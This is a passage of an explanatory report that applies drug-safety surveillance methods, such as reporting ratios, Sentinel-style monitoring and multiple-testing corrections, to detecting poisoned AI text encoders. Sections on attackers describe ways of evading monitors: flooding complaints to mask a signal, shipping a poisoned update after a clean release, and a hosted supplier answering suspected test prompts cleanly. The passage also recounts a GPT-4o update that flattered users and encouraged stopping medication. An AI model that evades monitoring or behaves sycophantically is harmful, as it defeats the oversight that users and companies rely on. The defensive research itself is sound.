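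Shared ancestry is a reason to test an encoder but doesn't prove that it is damaged, because later training may have repaired the fault or moved it. The right response in the meantime depends on the alternatives. A company with a trusted replacement can switch immediately, much as France could have withdrawn benfluorex in 1999 with little loss to patients. A hospital that depends on a specialised encoder may have to keep using it and test the known weakness regularly, as doctors do with fenfluramine.

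## Individual reports and the statistics of finding a signal

French regulators received two case reports about the drug benfluorex in 1999, ten years before they suspended it. Both came from spontaneous reporting, in which anyone who suspects that a medicine has caused harm can tell the authorities without waiting for a study. Such reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for, but they can't show how often those harms occur. A similar system for encoders would need software to supply most of the details in each report, because users rarely know which encoder processed their prompt.

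### From a doctor's report to a warning

Suppose a patient starts a new medicine and develops jaundice three weeks later. Her doctor suspects the drug and sends a report to the FDA. The patient could also report it herself or tell the manufacturer. The FDA's database uses codes from MedDRA, the shared dictionary of medical terms, so analysts can find similar cases even when doctors describe them in different words.

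Coding a report doesn't confirm the diagnosis. *Postvaccine Hepatitis Reports More Often Serious in Children vs Adults* (McCormick, 2026) describes a study that counted every report coded as hepatitis, whether or not a doctor had confirmed the disease.

FDA staff regularly search the database for patterns. According to FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, when they find a potential signal, they enter it in a tracking system, and the agency names the drug and the suspected risk in a public list for that quarter. At this stage the agency is still evaluating the signal and has not concluded that the drug caused the harm.

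If the evaluation finds no link, the FDA takes no action. Otherwise, the agency can require a new warning on the label or a programme to manage the risk, collect more data, or take the drug off the market. The jaundice report could therefore contribute to a warning even if nobody establishes what caused that patient's jaundice.

### The US system since March 2026

On March 11, 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform for reports about the products the agency regulates. Before that, the agency processed about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, which cost about $37 million a year to run. The FDA expects the change to save about $120 million over five years. AEMS began with drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food, and the agency planned to add medical devices, human food and tobacco products by the end of May. *Early Evaluation of the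 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) analysed more than 32 million reports.

The public can now see new reports almost immediately instead of waiting for a quarterly release, but faster publication doesn't make the reports more reliable. *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, points out that it is unclear how the FDA will check the reports' credibility.

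That headline also makes the change for vaccines sound larger than it was. The FDA runs the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Fiscus notes in *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* that the VAERS website, reporting infrastructure and reporting requirements stayed the same. AEMS gave people a new way to view the reports. An older tool, CDC WONDER, is still available and gives more detail about what happened to each patient, but it is harder to use.

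In October 2026, the US health department announced an updated monitoring system and payments for doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Electronic health records will also have to capture possible vaccine reactions, as the website History of Vaccines (2026) reports in *Vaccine Injuries Are Real, Rare, and Dwarfed by the Diseases They Prevent*. These measures could bring in many cases that doctors now don't report. They could also raise the number of reports even if the vaccines are no more harmful than before, so comparing totals from before and after the change would be misleading.

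### The proportional reporting ratio

A widely used drug may have thousands of reports only because many people take it, so analysts often look at the mix of complaints instead of the total. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular problem by the same share for other drugs.

The same calculation works for encoders. Suppose a reporting system has received these invented complaints:

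| | Lost image style | Any other complaint | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Encoder A | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| All other encoders | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

If $a$ and $b$ are the two counts for encoder A, and $c$ and $d$ are those for the other encoders, then

$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}=\frac{20/100}{200/10{,}000}=\frac{0.20}{0.02}=10.$$

Lost styles make up 20% of the complaints about encoder A and 2% of those about the other encoders, a ratio of 10. A ratio of 1 would mean that the shares were equal.

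Chance is an unlikely explanation for a ratio this high. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}-\frac{1}{a+b}+\frac{1}{c}-\frac{1}{c+d}}\approx0.21,$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 6.6 to 15.1. If encoder A had only 10 reports and 2 of them mentioned lost styles, the ratio would still be 10, but the interval would run from about 2.9 to 35.

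### Why a ratio of 10 doesn't mean ten times the risk

The PRR divides complaints by other complaints. To calculate a risk, an analyst would need to divide failures by the number of times people used the encoder, and the reports don't include that number. Suppose the other encoders processed 100 million prompts between them, so that they received 2 complaints about lost styles per million prompts. Encoder A's rate could then be higher, equal or lower:

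| Prompts processed by encoder A | Lost-style complaints per million prompts | Compared with other encoders |
|---:|---:|---|
| 1 million | 20 | Ten times as many |
| 10 million | 2 | The same |
| 100 million | 0.2 | One tenth as many |

The PRR is 10 in every row. In the second row, judging by the complaints, encoder A loses styles no more often than its rivals. Its PRR is high because it receives only a tenth as many complaints overall, so doing better at everything else makes it look worse on styles.

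Fixing an unrelated fault can raise the ratio in the same way. If the developer of encoder A had prevented 50 of the 80 other complaints, 20 of the remaining 50 complaints would be about lost styles. The PRR would double to 20, even though no more users had lost a style.

Even complaints per million prompts don't measure the failure rate, because most people who get a bad picture don't report it. The FDA warns that the reports it collects can't be used to estimate how often a reaction occurs. The hepatitis study has the same limit. It found that reports about children were more often serious than reports about adults, but it could not show whether any vaccine raised the risk of hepatitis because it lacked the number of doses given.

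Unlike a simple count, the PRR stays about the same on average when an encoder's users under-report all problems equally. If encoder A's users were only a tenth as likely to report problems of any kind, its 20 complaints out of 100 would become about 2 out of 10, and the expected ratio would still be 10. Under-reporting distorts the ratio when people report some problems more readily than others and the size of that difference varies between encoders.

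### Publicity, duplicates and masking

Publicity can cause that kind of distortion. Suppose encoder A has 82 complaints, of which 2 concern lost styles, so its PRR is 1.2. A popular article then claims that the encoder can't produce black-and-white pictures, and 18 readers report failures they would otherwise have ignored. Encoder A now has 20 such complaints out of 100, and its PRR is 10, although the encoder hasn't changed. The 18 failures may all be real, but users of other encoders had similar failures and no article prompting them to file reports. The dates of reports help, because a burst just after an article deserves more caution than a steady rise before it.

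Duplicate reports distort the results most when there are few reports. A patient, her doctor and the manufacturer may all report the same reaction, and the FDA acknowledges that its data contain many duplicates. If encoder A had 2 lost-style complaints out of 10 and both came from the same incident, removing one would leave 1 out of 9. The PRR would fall from 10 to about 5.6, and the confidence interval would run from about 0.9 to 35, which includes 1, meaning no difference.

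A third distortion, masking, hides signals instead of creating them. It occurs when products that share a problem supply much of the data they are compared against. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, reports about the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines dominated VAERS. One FDA method compared each vaccine with the whole database, so a reaction that both vaccines caused would raise both the expected and the observed levels of reporting. In *Possible flaws found in early US COVID vaccine safety monitoring* (Tribe, 2026), Helen Petousis-Harris, a vaccine researcher at the University of Auckland, compares this to looking for a brake defect in red cars at a repair shop where nearly every car is red.

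That method failed to flag myocarditis, a heart inflammation that the vaccines cause in rare cases. Other analyses of VAERS and other monitoring systems identified it during 2021. Petousis-Harris argues that the failure of one method doesn't mean the whole system failed, or that vaccines caused the hundreds of other conditions in the reports.

Masking could be a serious problem for encoders because so many of them are modified copies of one another. Suppose encoders A and B share a damaged ancestor. Each has 10,000 complaints, and 2,000 of these concern lost styles. All other encoders together have 1,000 complaints, including 20 about lost styles. Comparing A with everything else gives

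$$\frac{2{,}000/10{,}000}{2{,}020/11{,}000}\approx1.1,$$

which looks harmless. Leaving B out of the comparison gives a PRR of 10. Analysts therefore need to know which encoders are related before they choose a comparison group.

An attacker could also hide damage deliberately. In the first example, adding 900 invented complaints about slow performance would reduce the share of complaints about lost styles to 20 out of 1,000 and bring the PRR down to 1. The 20 real complaints would still be there, so analysts should track the number of complaints about each problem as well as the ratios.

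### How often case reports have led to withdrawals

Despite these weaknesses, regulators have acted on case reports many times. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) examines the best evidence available before each product was first withdrawn. That evidence was case reports for 330 of the 462 products (71%), and randomised studies or systematic reviews for only 33 (about 7%).

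The share has fallen over time. Case reports were the main evidence for 85% of the withdrawn products launched in the 1950s, 64% of those from the 1990s, and 35% of those from 2000 to 2008. The last figure is based on only 26 products and leaves out any drug from those years that regulators withdrew after 2013, the year of the last withdrawal in the review.

These results show that regulators often acted without a formal study, but they don't show that every withdrawal was right. The review started with withdrawn products, so it can't show how many case reports were false alarms. Only 43 of the products were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in only one country each. Some of those 179 may never have been sold elsewhere, but the pattern suggests that regulators disagreed about how much evidence was enough.

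Reports also did not always lead to quick action. The median delay between the first report of a reaction and the first withdrawal of the drug was six years overall and three years for drugs launched after 1960. Reactions to newer drugs tended to reach the medical literature sooner, but Onakpoya and colleagues found that withdrawals did not become correspondingly faster.

### Reports that nobody sends

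Many harms never reach a reporting system. Onakpoya and colleagues cite evidence that doctors report reactions selectively and seldom report those that put patients in hospital. Possible reasons include forgetfulness, conflicts of interest and not knowing how to use the system. For benfluorex, the reports amounted to about 1% of the cases that doctors later linked to the drug.

Low reporting rates make rare harms especially hard to find. Suppose 100,000 people take a drug that harms 1 in 1,000 of them, so there are 100 cases. If doctors report 10% of cases, the regulator can expect about ten reports, which may be enough to notice the harm. If they report 1%, the regulator can expect only one report, and there is about a 37% chance that it receives none.

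A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, especially when the harm resembles a common illness or the patient has another obvious explanation for it. Both problems apply to encoder damage, because image generators often make mistakes and users can easily blame their own prompts.

### Reporting systems for AI

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting system for AI, partly inspired by VAERS. People who interact with a particular AI system would report problems, an organisation would combine the reports over time, and certain patterns would trigger action. As far as Dai and colleagues know, no public system of this kind is in mainstream use for AI.

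Their main example is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them too readily. People posted examples online of it encouraging users to stop taking their medication or endorsing conspiracy theories. OpenAI had not identified the problem before release but reversed the update by April 29, about a week later.

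Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts crudely combined reports by showing OpenAI that many people had the same complaint. Around the same time, Reddit users described severe mental health crises that they linked to ChatGPT, but these accounts did not lead to such decisive public action. This may be because Reddit threads present individual stories instead of a visible pattern, but Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the problem was also harder to fix than sycophancy, which OpenAI could undo by restoring the previous model.

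The episode is good evidence that users can find a fault that a developer's tests missed. It is a poor guide to whether they would find encoder damage, because sycophancy affected nearly everyone and led to funny or alarming posts. Few people would post about asking for a black-and-white photograph of a cat and getting a colour one.

Another of their examples is closer to the encoder problem. A hospital system collected clinicians' comments on an AI tool that writes notes during appointments. Analysts could search the comments for narrow faults, such as errors with medicines taken on a schedule. The clinicians could recognise a bad note because they had been at the appointment, and the hospital knew which product they were using. A company that builds an image generator from a downloaded encoder is in a similar position to the hospital because it knows which encoder it installed and can replace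 it.

Who runs the reporting system matters more for encoders than for most products. Dai and colleagues note that a developer collecting reports on its own AI system has the most information and can fix faults directly, but may ignore the results. If an encoder's publisher also poisoned it, sending the reports there would warn the attacker without helping anyone else. An independent organisation or the companies using the encoder should receive them instead.

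Analysts also need to avoid too many false alarms. If they calculated a ratio for each of 25 kinds of complaint about each of 200 encoders, they would have 5,000 ratios. Even if no encoder had an unusual problem, about 125 of the 95% confidence intervals would lie entirely above 1 by chance. Checking again every week would add more false alarms. Dai and colleagues describe an earlier method for detecting discrimination that uses a sequential test, which limits the overall chance of a false alarm even when analysts check repeatedly as reports arrive.

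### California's case for adverse event reporting

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue for a government-run adverse event reporting system in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested. They say such a system lets a regulator learn about harms without listing them all in advance. It could also help companies fix shared weaknesses before those weaknesses cause more damage, and it places little burden on the reporting companies when nothing goes wrong.

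Governments would have to decide which events count, what a report must contain, who must or may report, and who sees the results. Bommasani and colleagues recommend mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. They cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions, so a mandate alone would not solve under-reporting. They suggest legal protection or other incentives for people who report. For example, NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the US aviation regulator.

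They also recommend starting with a narrow list of harms, because overly broad rules in other fields have sometimes buried useful reports among irrelevant ones. This is sensible for a regulator with limited staff, but it would probably exclude most encoder damage. A failed black-and-white picture causes no injury and almost no loss to the user. Thousands of such failures might never count as reportable events, even though they could be the first sign that someone had tampered with an encoder that hospitals or search engines also use.

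Developers could instead collect minor complaints themselves and tell the regulator only when a pattern passes an agreed threshold. This would spare the government trivial reports while preserving the evidence needed to recognise a fault.

### Why incident databases can't supply these rates

Several organisations already collect AI incidents, but Dai and colleagues point out that most entries are news events. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, while the OECD searches news reports automatically. One entry in the AI Incident Database is about police in New Orleans using facial recognition software that the city had banned, but it doesn't describe a particular failure of the system.

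Calculating a proportional reporting ratio requires many complaints about the same encoder, sorted by type, and a comparable set for other encoders. Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of prompts each encoder processed. News-based databases contain neither these sets of complaints nor the prompt counts. They can show how many reported events involved privacy or discrimination, but these totals depend on what journalists find interesting as well as on what goes wrong.

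Adding more news stories wouldn't solve this. Newspapers might cover a poisoned encoder once researchers had found it, but they are unlikely to cover the thousands of small failures that could have led researchers to it.

### Would anyone report a damaged encoder?

Most users who lost a style would probably reword the prompt and not report the problem. Those who did complain would blame the image generator, since its name is the only one they know.

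Yet even a very low reporting rate could be enough for a large service to find a signal. The generator in the earlier example receives a million prompts a day, including 2,000 requests for monochrome pictures. With a damaged encoder, 26% of those requests fail, or 520 a day. If users report 1 in 1,000 of these failures, the service receives about 16 complaints a month. With a clean encoder and a 3% failure rate, it would receive about two.

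Those 16 complaints are easy to miss if the form only has a box for "bad picture". If 5% of all prompts fail for ordinary reasons, the same reporting rate produces about 1,500 complaints a month. An extra 14 would not be noticeable in that total, but a rise from two to 16 in a separate category for lost styles would be. For a large service, sorting complaints correctly could matter more than persuading more people to complain.

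Under the same assumptions, a small service with 10,000 prompts a day would receive only about two monochrome complaints a year. The damage would become visible only if many small services pooled their reports and each report identified the encoder. Without the encoder's identity, 50 companies using the same damaged file would each have one or two unexplained complaints about products with different names.

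Professional users might be the most valuable source of reports. A photographer who makes hundreds of monochrome pictures a week would notice a 26% failure rate and would have a reason to report it. But unusual professional uses would be covered less well than common ones, so the number of reports about a style would partly reflect how many professionals use it.

### What a useful report would contain

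Users should have to enter very little in the report form. A button beside each picture could offer a few choices, such as "wrong style", "wrong subject" or "missing object", with space for a comment. The software could attach the rest automatically, because it has that information when the picture appears.

| Information | Who supplies it | What analysts would use it for |
|---|---|---|
| What was wrong with the picture | User | Separating lost styles from other complaints |
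| Whether the user had already heard of the problem | User | Estimating the effect of publicity |
| The prompt, including any words the service added | Software | Grouping failures by meaning |
| The picture, random seed and settings | Software | Reproducing the failure |
| The name, version and checksum of every text encoder | Software | Combining reports from different products |
| The version of the rest of the generator | Software | Looking for causes other than the encoder |
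| The date and an anonymous code for the user | Software | Finding duplicates and sudden bursts |
| Each encoder's parent and later training | Developer | Finding relatives and choosing a fair comparison group |

A report should give the prompt as the encoder received it, including any added words, because many services rewrite a user's request first. If the service had dropped the word "monochrome", the encoder would not be at fault. Some generators use three or four text encoders, so a report that names only one could lead investigators to the wrong file.

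Services should publish prompt counts separately from individual reports. Each could release monthly totals for every encoder, broken down by common kinds of request. Analysts could then calculate complaints per million monochrome prompts, which is still not a failure rate but avoids the main weakness of the PRR.

Prompts can also contain names, medical details or other private information, so users should be able to see what they are sending and leave out the prompt. A report without the prompt would still count towards the total for its category, but nobody could use it to reproduce the failure or tell whether "grayscale" and "monochrome" had failed equally often.

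With the prompt and the encoder's identity, an engineer can rerun a reported failure on the suspect encoder and a reference encoder. But reusing the original seeds would bias the comparison. Suppose encoder A is undamaged, and it and the reference encoder both fail on 3% of monochrome requests. Users report only failures, so if they report 20 pictures from encoder A, all 20 would fail again on it, while the reference encoder might fail on only one or two. Encoder A would look much worse because the engineer tested only pictures on which it had already failed.

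New seeds remove most of this bias. The engineer could run each of the 20 prompts with 50 new seeds on both encoders, making 1,000 pictures with each. If both fail about 30 times, the original complaints were probably bad luck. If encoder A fails 260 times and the reference encoder 30 times, encoder A handles those prompts much worse. The engineer should then try new monochrome prompts, because encoder A may happen to do unusually badly on a few of the reported ones.

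## Planned monitoring of deployed encoders

A reporting system works only if someone notices a fault and decides to report it. Drug regulators therefore also search for harm in records that insurers and hospitals already keep. Companies that use encoders can test them directly, without waiting for a user to run into trouble. The tests take few resources, but repeating them produces false alarms, and even a true alarm is of little use unless someone is required to respond.

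### How the FDA searches health records

The FDA's Sentinel system uses medical bills and electronic health records from insurers and healthcare organisations. The Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* explains that these organisations keep their own data. Each converts its records to a common format and removes or masks details that directly identify patients. According to the FDA, a coordinating centre sends every organisation the same program for each study, and each runs it on its own records and returns de-identified results. The organisations are currently adding to the records of about 138.7 million people, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*.

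Suppose the FDA wants to know whether a new drug causes liver failure. The program could find people who started the drug and similar people who started an older one, then count hospital admissions for liver failure in each group. The records include people who took the drug and stayed well, so analysts can calculate rates, which they can't do from individual reports.

Sentinel also checks the data before anyone uses them. A program looks for missing values and for contradictions between tables, and staff then compare each new batch with the previous one. Without that comparison, a change in how one insurer codes its bills could look like a sudden rise in a disease.

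By the FDA's count, Sentinel had completed 784 analyses since 2016. They contributed to 12 labelling changes, four safety communications, one withdrawal and the lifting of special safety restrictions in two cases. An analysis that finds no extra risk can be just as useful, so the share that led to action isn't a success rate. But Sentinel can only count what doctors record. Most of the leaking heart valves in the benfluorex trial caused no symptoms, so few of them would have appeared in a medical bill.

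### Outcomes the drug can't cause

People who take a drug often differ from people who don't. The French insurer's study of benfluorex had no record of patients' weight, so obesity might explain part of the difference in valve disease. Analysts can check for this kind of bias with a negative control, an outcome that the drug can't cause but that the same bias would affect. Knee replacement would be a reasonable choice for benfluorex, since obesity makes it more likely and the drug probably doesn't. If users had 1.3 times as many knee replacements as non-users, analysts would suspect that obesity had also inflated the figure for valve disease. Snakebites would be a poor choice because obesity doesn't affect them, so a ratio of 1 wouldn't rule out bias from obesity.

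A study of flu vaccination shows how large the bias can be. In *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, Jackson, Jackson and colleagues (2006) followed 72,527 people aged 65 or over across eight years. Vaccinated people died at 0.56 times the rate of unvaccinated people during the flu season, but at 0.39 times the rate before it, when there was little flu to prevent. The vaccine can't explain the difference before the season, which presumably arose because healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated. Adjusting for the diagnoses in people's medical records moved the ratios even further from 1. The vaccine may still have worked, but this comparison couldn't measure how well.

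Analysts may excuse a failed check if they like the main result. *Active Safety Surveillance Using Real‐World Evidence (ASSURE) Implementation* describes how Johnson & Johnson's system, modelled partly on Sentinel, guards against this: it hides results until the data and study design pass checks for bias. Someone monitoring an encoder could do the same by looking at the control prompts first. If "a photo of a bus" has drifted as far as "a grayscale photo of a bus", the cause may be a software change that affects every prompt.

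The tester can also compare two copies of the reference encoder as though one of them were suspect. Any apparent damage must then come from the testing procedure.

### What a monitoring programme needs

Monitoring starts with a register that records which products use which version of an encoder. Here is an invented one:

| Product | Encoder | Made from | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster generator | A | Original release | January to May |
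| Poster generator | B | A | Since May |
| Photo search | A | Original release | Since March |
| X-ray search | C | B | Since June |

If a laboratory finds that encoder B can no longer handle black-and-white photography, it can use the register to trace B to the poster generator and to the X-ray search, whose encoder is a modified copy of B. Photo search and posters made before May are probably safe. Companies may not want competitors to know which encoders they use, but the register's operator could keep the entries private and contact only the companies affected.

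Like a laboratory panel, the programme also needs a reference encoder, control prompts and a set of honestly retrained encoders. A company that regularly retrains its own encoder should renew the set of retrained encoders whenever it changes its retraining method.

How often to test depends on where the encoder runs. A downloaded file doesn't change by itself, so repeating the same prompts every week would give the same embeddings. Recalculating the file's checksum takes seconds and confirms that nobody has replaced it. Repeating the prompts is more useful after an update, or when a supplier runs the encoder on its own computers and could change it without notice. New prompts are useful even if the encoder hasn't changed, because they cover meanings that earlier tests missed.

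Someone must also decide how much damage is too much. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose setting a tolerance $\tau$ and raising an alarm only when there is good evidence that performance $M$ has fallen by more than that:

$$M_{\text{before}}-M_{\text{after}}>\tau.$$

The rule comes from work on AI that makes medical predictions, but it suits encoders too. Suppose a company tolerates a fall of 5 percentage points. In a test with 200 pictures per encoder, the reference encoder handles 97% of monochrome requests correctly and the suspect encoder 90%. The difference is 7 points with a standard error of about 2.4, so the suspect encoder is almost certainly worse. But 7 is less than one standard error above the tolerance, so the company can't yet conclude that the fall exceeds 5 points. With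 2,000 pictures per encoder, the standard error would be about 0.8 points, and the same difference would be enough to support that conclusion.

Finally, someone needs to be responsible for acting on an alarm. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, argue that hospitals should set up units to monitor their AI, with the power to have a model revised or suspended. A company that builds image generators could give one named engineer the authority to restore the previous encoder. Most organisations seem far from having such arrangements. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites a survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small firms, monitored the AI systems they used.

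### Fifty neighbourhoods a week

Suppose a company tests 50 semantic neighbourhoods every week with fresh prompts. For each one, it raises an alarm if the result would occur less than 5% of the time with an undamaged encoder. If nothing is wrong, it should still expect

$$50\times0.05=2.5$$

false alarms a week, or 130 a year. If the tests are independent, the chance of a week with none is $0.95^{50}$, about 8%. Engineers who investigate 130 false alarms a year will probably stop taking them seriously.

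The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The threshold for each neighbourhood is then 0.1%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a given week to at most 5%. However, more real damage goes unnoticed. The approximate figures in the table below assume that damage raises the failure rate in one neighbourhood from 3% to 8%.

| Rule | Pictures a week | False alarms a year | Chance of detecting the damage in one week |
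|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% level, 250 pictures per encoder | 25,000 | 130 | 79% |
| 0.1% level, 250 pictures per encoder | 25,000 | 2.6 | 27% |
| 0.1% level, 635 pictures per encoder | 63,500 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 5% level, then a retest at the 1% level with 500 pictures per encoder | 27,500 | 1.3 | 70% |

With the same number of pictures, the correction reduces the chance of detection from 79% to 27%. Restoring it to 79% takes about two and a half times as many pictures. Retesting takes fewer, because the company makes extra pictures only for the two or three neighbourhoods that trigger an alarm each week. The retest must use new prompts, since the old ones would tend to reproduce any chance result that caused the first alarm.

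Missing the damage in one week is less serious if the tests continue. With a 27% chance of detection each week, the company would detect it after about four weeks on average. That delay would probably be acceptable for a poster generator, but a hospital's X-ray search might need the larger test.

A less strict correction limits the share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. One common version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the 50 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.001, the second with 0.002, and so on. It then flags the last p-value that is below its limit and all those before it. If the smallest three were 0.0004, 0.0011 and 0.0025 and the rest were above 0.05, this procedure would flag all three, while Bonferroni would flag only the first. Dolin and colleagues recommend related methods that also work when results keep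 arriving and analysts check them repeatedly.

Weekly tests can also miss damage that is too small to stand out in any one week. Feng and colleagues describe a tool from factory quality control, the cumulative sum chart, which adds up small excesses over time. If $x_t$ is the number of failures in week $t$ and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation, the running total is

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-k).$$

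Suppose a service makes 100 monochrome test pictures a week and expects three failures. It sets $k$ at 5 and raises an alarm when the total passes 8. Failures of 3, 4, 8, 9 and 7 in successive weeks give totals of 0, 0, 3, 7 and 9, so the alarm comes in the fifth week. No single week's count would have raised an alarm at the 0.1% level. Setting the alarm limit below 8 would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms.

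### Finding the cause by swapping encoders

Once a retest confirms an alarm, the company needs to know whether the encoder is responsible. It can swap the suspect encoder for the reference one and rerun the same prompts with the same seeds. This is a cleaner test than stopping and restarting a drug, because a patient's illness may change in the meantime. Suppose that out of 1,000 prompts, 20 fail with both encoders, 240 fail only with the suspect one, and 10 fail only with the reference. The 20 shared failures don't help distinguish the encoders. If the encoders were equally good, the other 250 would split about evenly, so a split of 240 to 10 is overwhelming evidence that the encoder matters.

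Products often change in several places at once. If a new encoder and a new image-generating model arrived in the same update, the engineer should test all four combinations. These invented failure rates show how the results would differ:

| Combination | Fault in the encoder | Fault in the image model | Fault only when combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old encoder, old image model | 3% | 3% | 3% |
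| New encoder, old image model | 26% | 3% | 3% |
| Old encoder, new image model | 3% | 26% | 3% |
| New encoder, new image model | 26% | 26% | 26% |

The result in the last column can occur even if neither part is damaged. Developers sometimes train an image model to work with a particular encoder, and the pair may fail if only one of them later changes. Switching to a reference encoder can also produce bad pictures because the image model has adapted to the suspect one. A generator with three text encoders has eight combinations of old and new encoders, which is still a manageable number to test.

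A clear result from these tests shows that the change of encoder caused the failures, but not that anyone poisoned the encoder. Honest retraining or a corrupted file could have done the same damage. Evidence of an attack has to come from elsewhere, such as a working trigger or a file that differs from the one its publisher released. The engineer should therefore save the suspect file, the settings and the pictures before restoring the old version, because restoring it could destroy the only evidence of how the damage happened.

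### Monitoring without a clean reference

A company that has only the suspect encoder can save the encoder's embeddings of a few thousand prompts on the first day and compare later results with them. This detects any later change that affects those prompts, but it misses damage that was already present on the first day, because that damage is part of the baseline.

In a related test of hosted language models, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services with answers from the models they said they were running, and found differences at 11. Compression or different settings could explain these differences, so they aren't evidence of tampering. Encoders are easier to test because they should give nearly the same embedding for the same input every time, while language models choose their words partly at random. But Gao and colleagues had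 the original models for comparison, and a company without the original encoder can only detect changes since its first test.

Much of the work on monitoring without labels tracks a model's inputs. Labels here are the correct answers, such as a confirmed diagnosis, which may arrive months after the prediction or never. Feng and colleagues point out that hospitals can chart changes in the inputs without waiting for outcomes. This is a poor way to find a damaged encoder. If requests for monochrome pictures double because of a photography festival, the average embedding will move even though the encoder is fine. Poisoning changes how the encoder represents prompts, but not the prompts themselves. Running the same test prompts each time keeps a change in the inputs from being mistaken for a change in the encoder.

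Some failures, such as colour in a black-and-white picture, are easy to count without any reference. For requests such as "watercolour", a person or another AI model has to judge the result. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam et al., 2026) recommends that an automated judge come from a different family of models than the one it assesses, and that developers check its verdicts against people's. Using a different family is especially important here because many automated judges of pictures use CLIP, and a judge built on the suspect encoder could share its fault and approve the wrong pictures.

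A tester can also compare the suspect encoder with unrelated ones by how each ranks the similarity of phrases, since their embeddings aren't directly comparable. In a healthy encoder, "a grayscale photo of a bus" should probably be closer to "a monochrome photo of a bus" than to "a photo of a bus". If four other encoders produce this ranking for nearly every subject and the suspect encoder often doesn't, that neighbourhood is worth examining more closely. This method should find large distortions, but it will miss small ones, and an encoder trained for a specialist purpose may rank phrases differently for legitimate reasons. Encoders derived from the same model may also have the same fault, so the comparison group has to be varied.

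### Attackers, updates and identical copies

Unlike drug molecules, attackers can respond to surveillance. They could keep the poisoning from affecting known test prompts, such as those in a published laboratory panel. They could also publish a clean encoder, wait until many companies have installed it, and then release a poisoned update. Testing only the first version would miss this, so every update needs a full test before it goes into a product.

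A dishonest supplier that hosts its own encoder could process suspected test prompts with a clean encoder and all other prompts with the poisoned one. Testers can make their prompts harder to identify by sending them through ordinary customer accounts, at ordinary times, mixed with real requests, but they can't rule out this kind of cheating. A company that needs strong assurance should run the encoder itself.

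Monitoring can also miss gradual change if it compares each version only with the one before. Suppose each update turns the embedding of a monochrome prompt by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. The semantic drift score (SDS) between consecutive versions is $1-\cos(0.1)\approx0.005$, which would probably fall within most limits. After ten updates in the same direction, the embedding has turned by 1 radian, and its SDS relative to the original is $1-\cos(1)\approx0.46$. Drift can accumulate this way even when no update is malicious. Monitors should therefore compare each version with the original reference as well as its immediate predecessor.

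Harm can also spread faster from an encoder than from a drug. A drug reaches patients one prescription at a time, but a supplier can replace a hosted encoder for every customer overnight. With weekly tests, a bad replacement could go undetected for up to a week, so hosted encoders need at least a small test with fixed prompts every hour or so. Restoring the old version can be just as quick as replacing it.

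The most useful difference between encoders and patients is that exact copies of an encoder fail identically, so what one laboratory finds applies to every copy. Sentinel needs data from millions of people because each body responds differently. If 50 companies run the same encoder file on the same 100 prompts, they all get the same 100 embeddings, but if each runs a different 100, together they cover 5,000. By the rule of three, finding no damage in 100 random prompts is consistent with a damage rate of up to 3%, while finding none in 5,000 lowers that limit to 0.06%.

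Monitoring for collateral damage, like a laboratory panel, would still miss a backdoor that doesn't affect the encoder's output on ordinary prompts, such as Chen and Zhu's single-token attack.

### Privacy, cost and checking where the file came from

Monitoring with invented prompts needs no information about users. Companies need real prompts only to learn what people ask for and how often. As in Sentinel, each company could run a shared program on its own logs and return only the number of requests in each neighbourhood. Very small counts would still need care, since a single request about a rare disease might identify someone.

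Embeddings aren't a safe substitute for stored prompts. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) recovered 92% of short passages word for word from their embeddings. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also warn that data held separately by each organisation may limit monitoring across organisations. Invented prompts avoid most of that problem too, because a laboratory with the file can run the tests without anyone's data.

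How much monitoring adds to a service's workload depends mostly on the service's size. The basic weekly programme above needs 25,000 pictures, which would add less than 0.4% to the workload of a service that makes a million pictures a day, but about 36% for one that makes 10,000. Small services would therefore do better to share the work or to test only after updates. A shared programme also needs a reliable source of money. According to the FDA, drug companies have questioned whether even Sentinel's proposed funding model is sustainable.

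Checking a file's origin is much cheaper. A publisher can sign an encoder with a secret digital key, and anyone can then confirm that the file came from that publisher and hasn't changed since. The two methods detect different problems:

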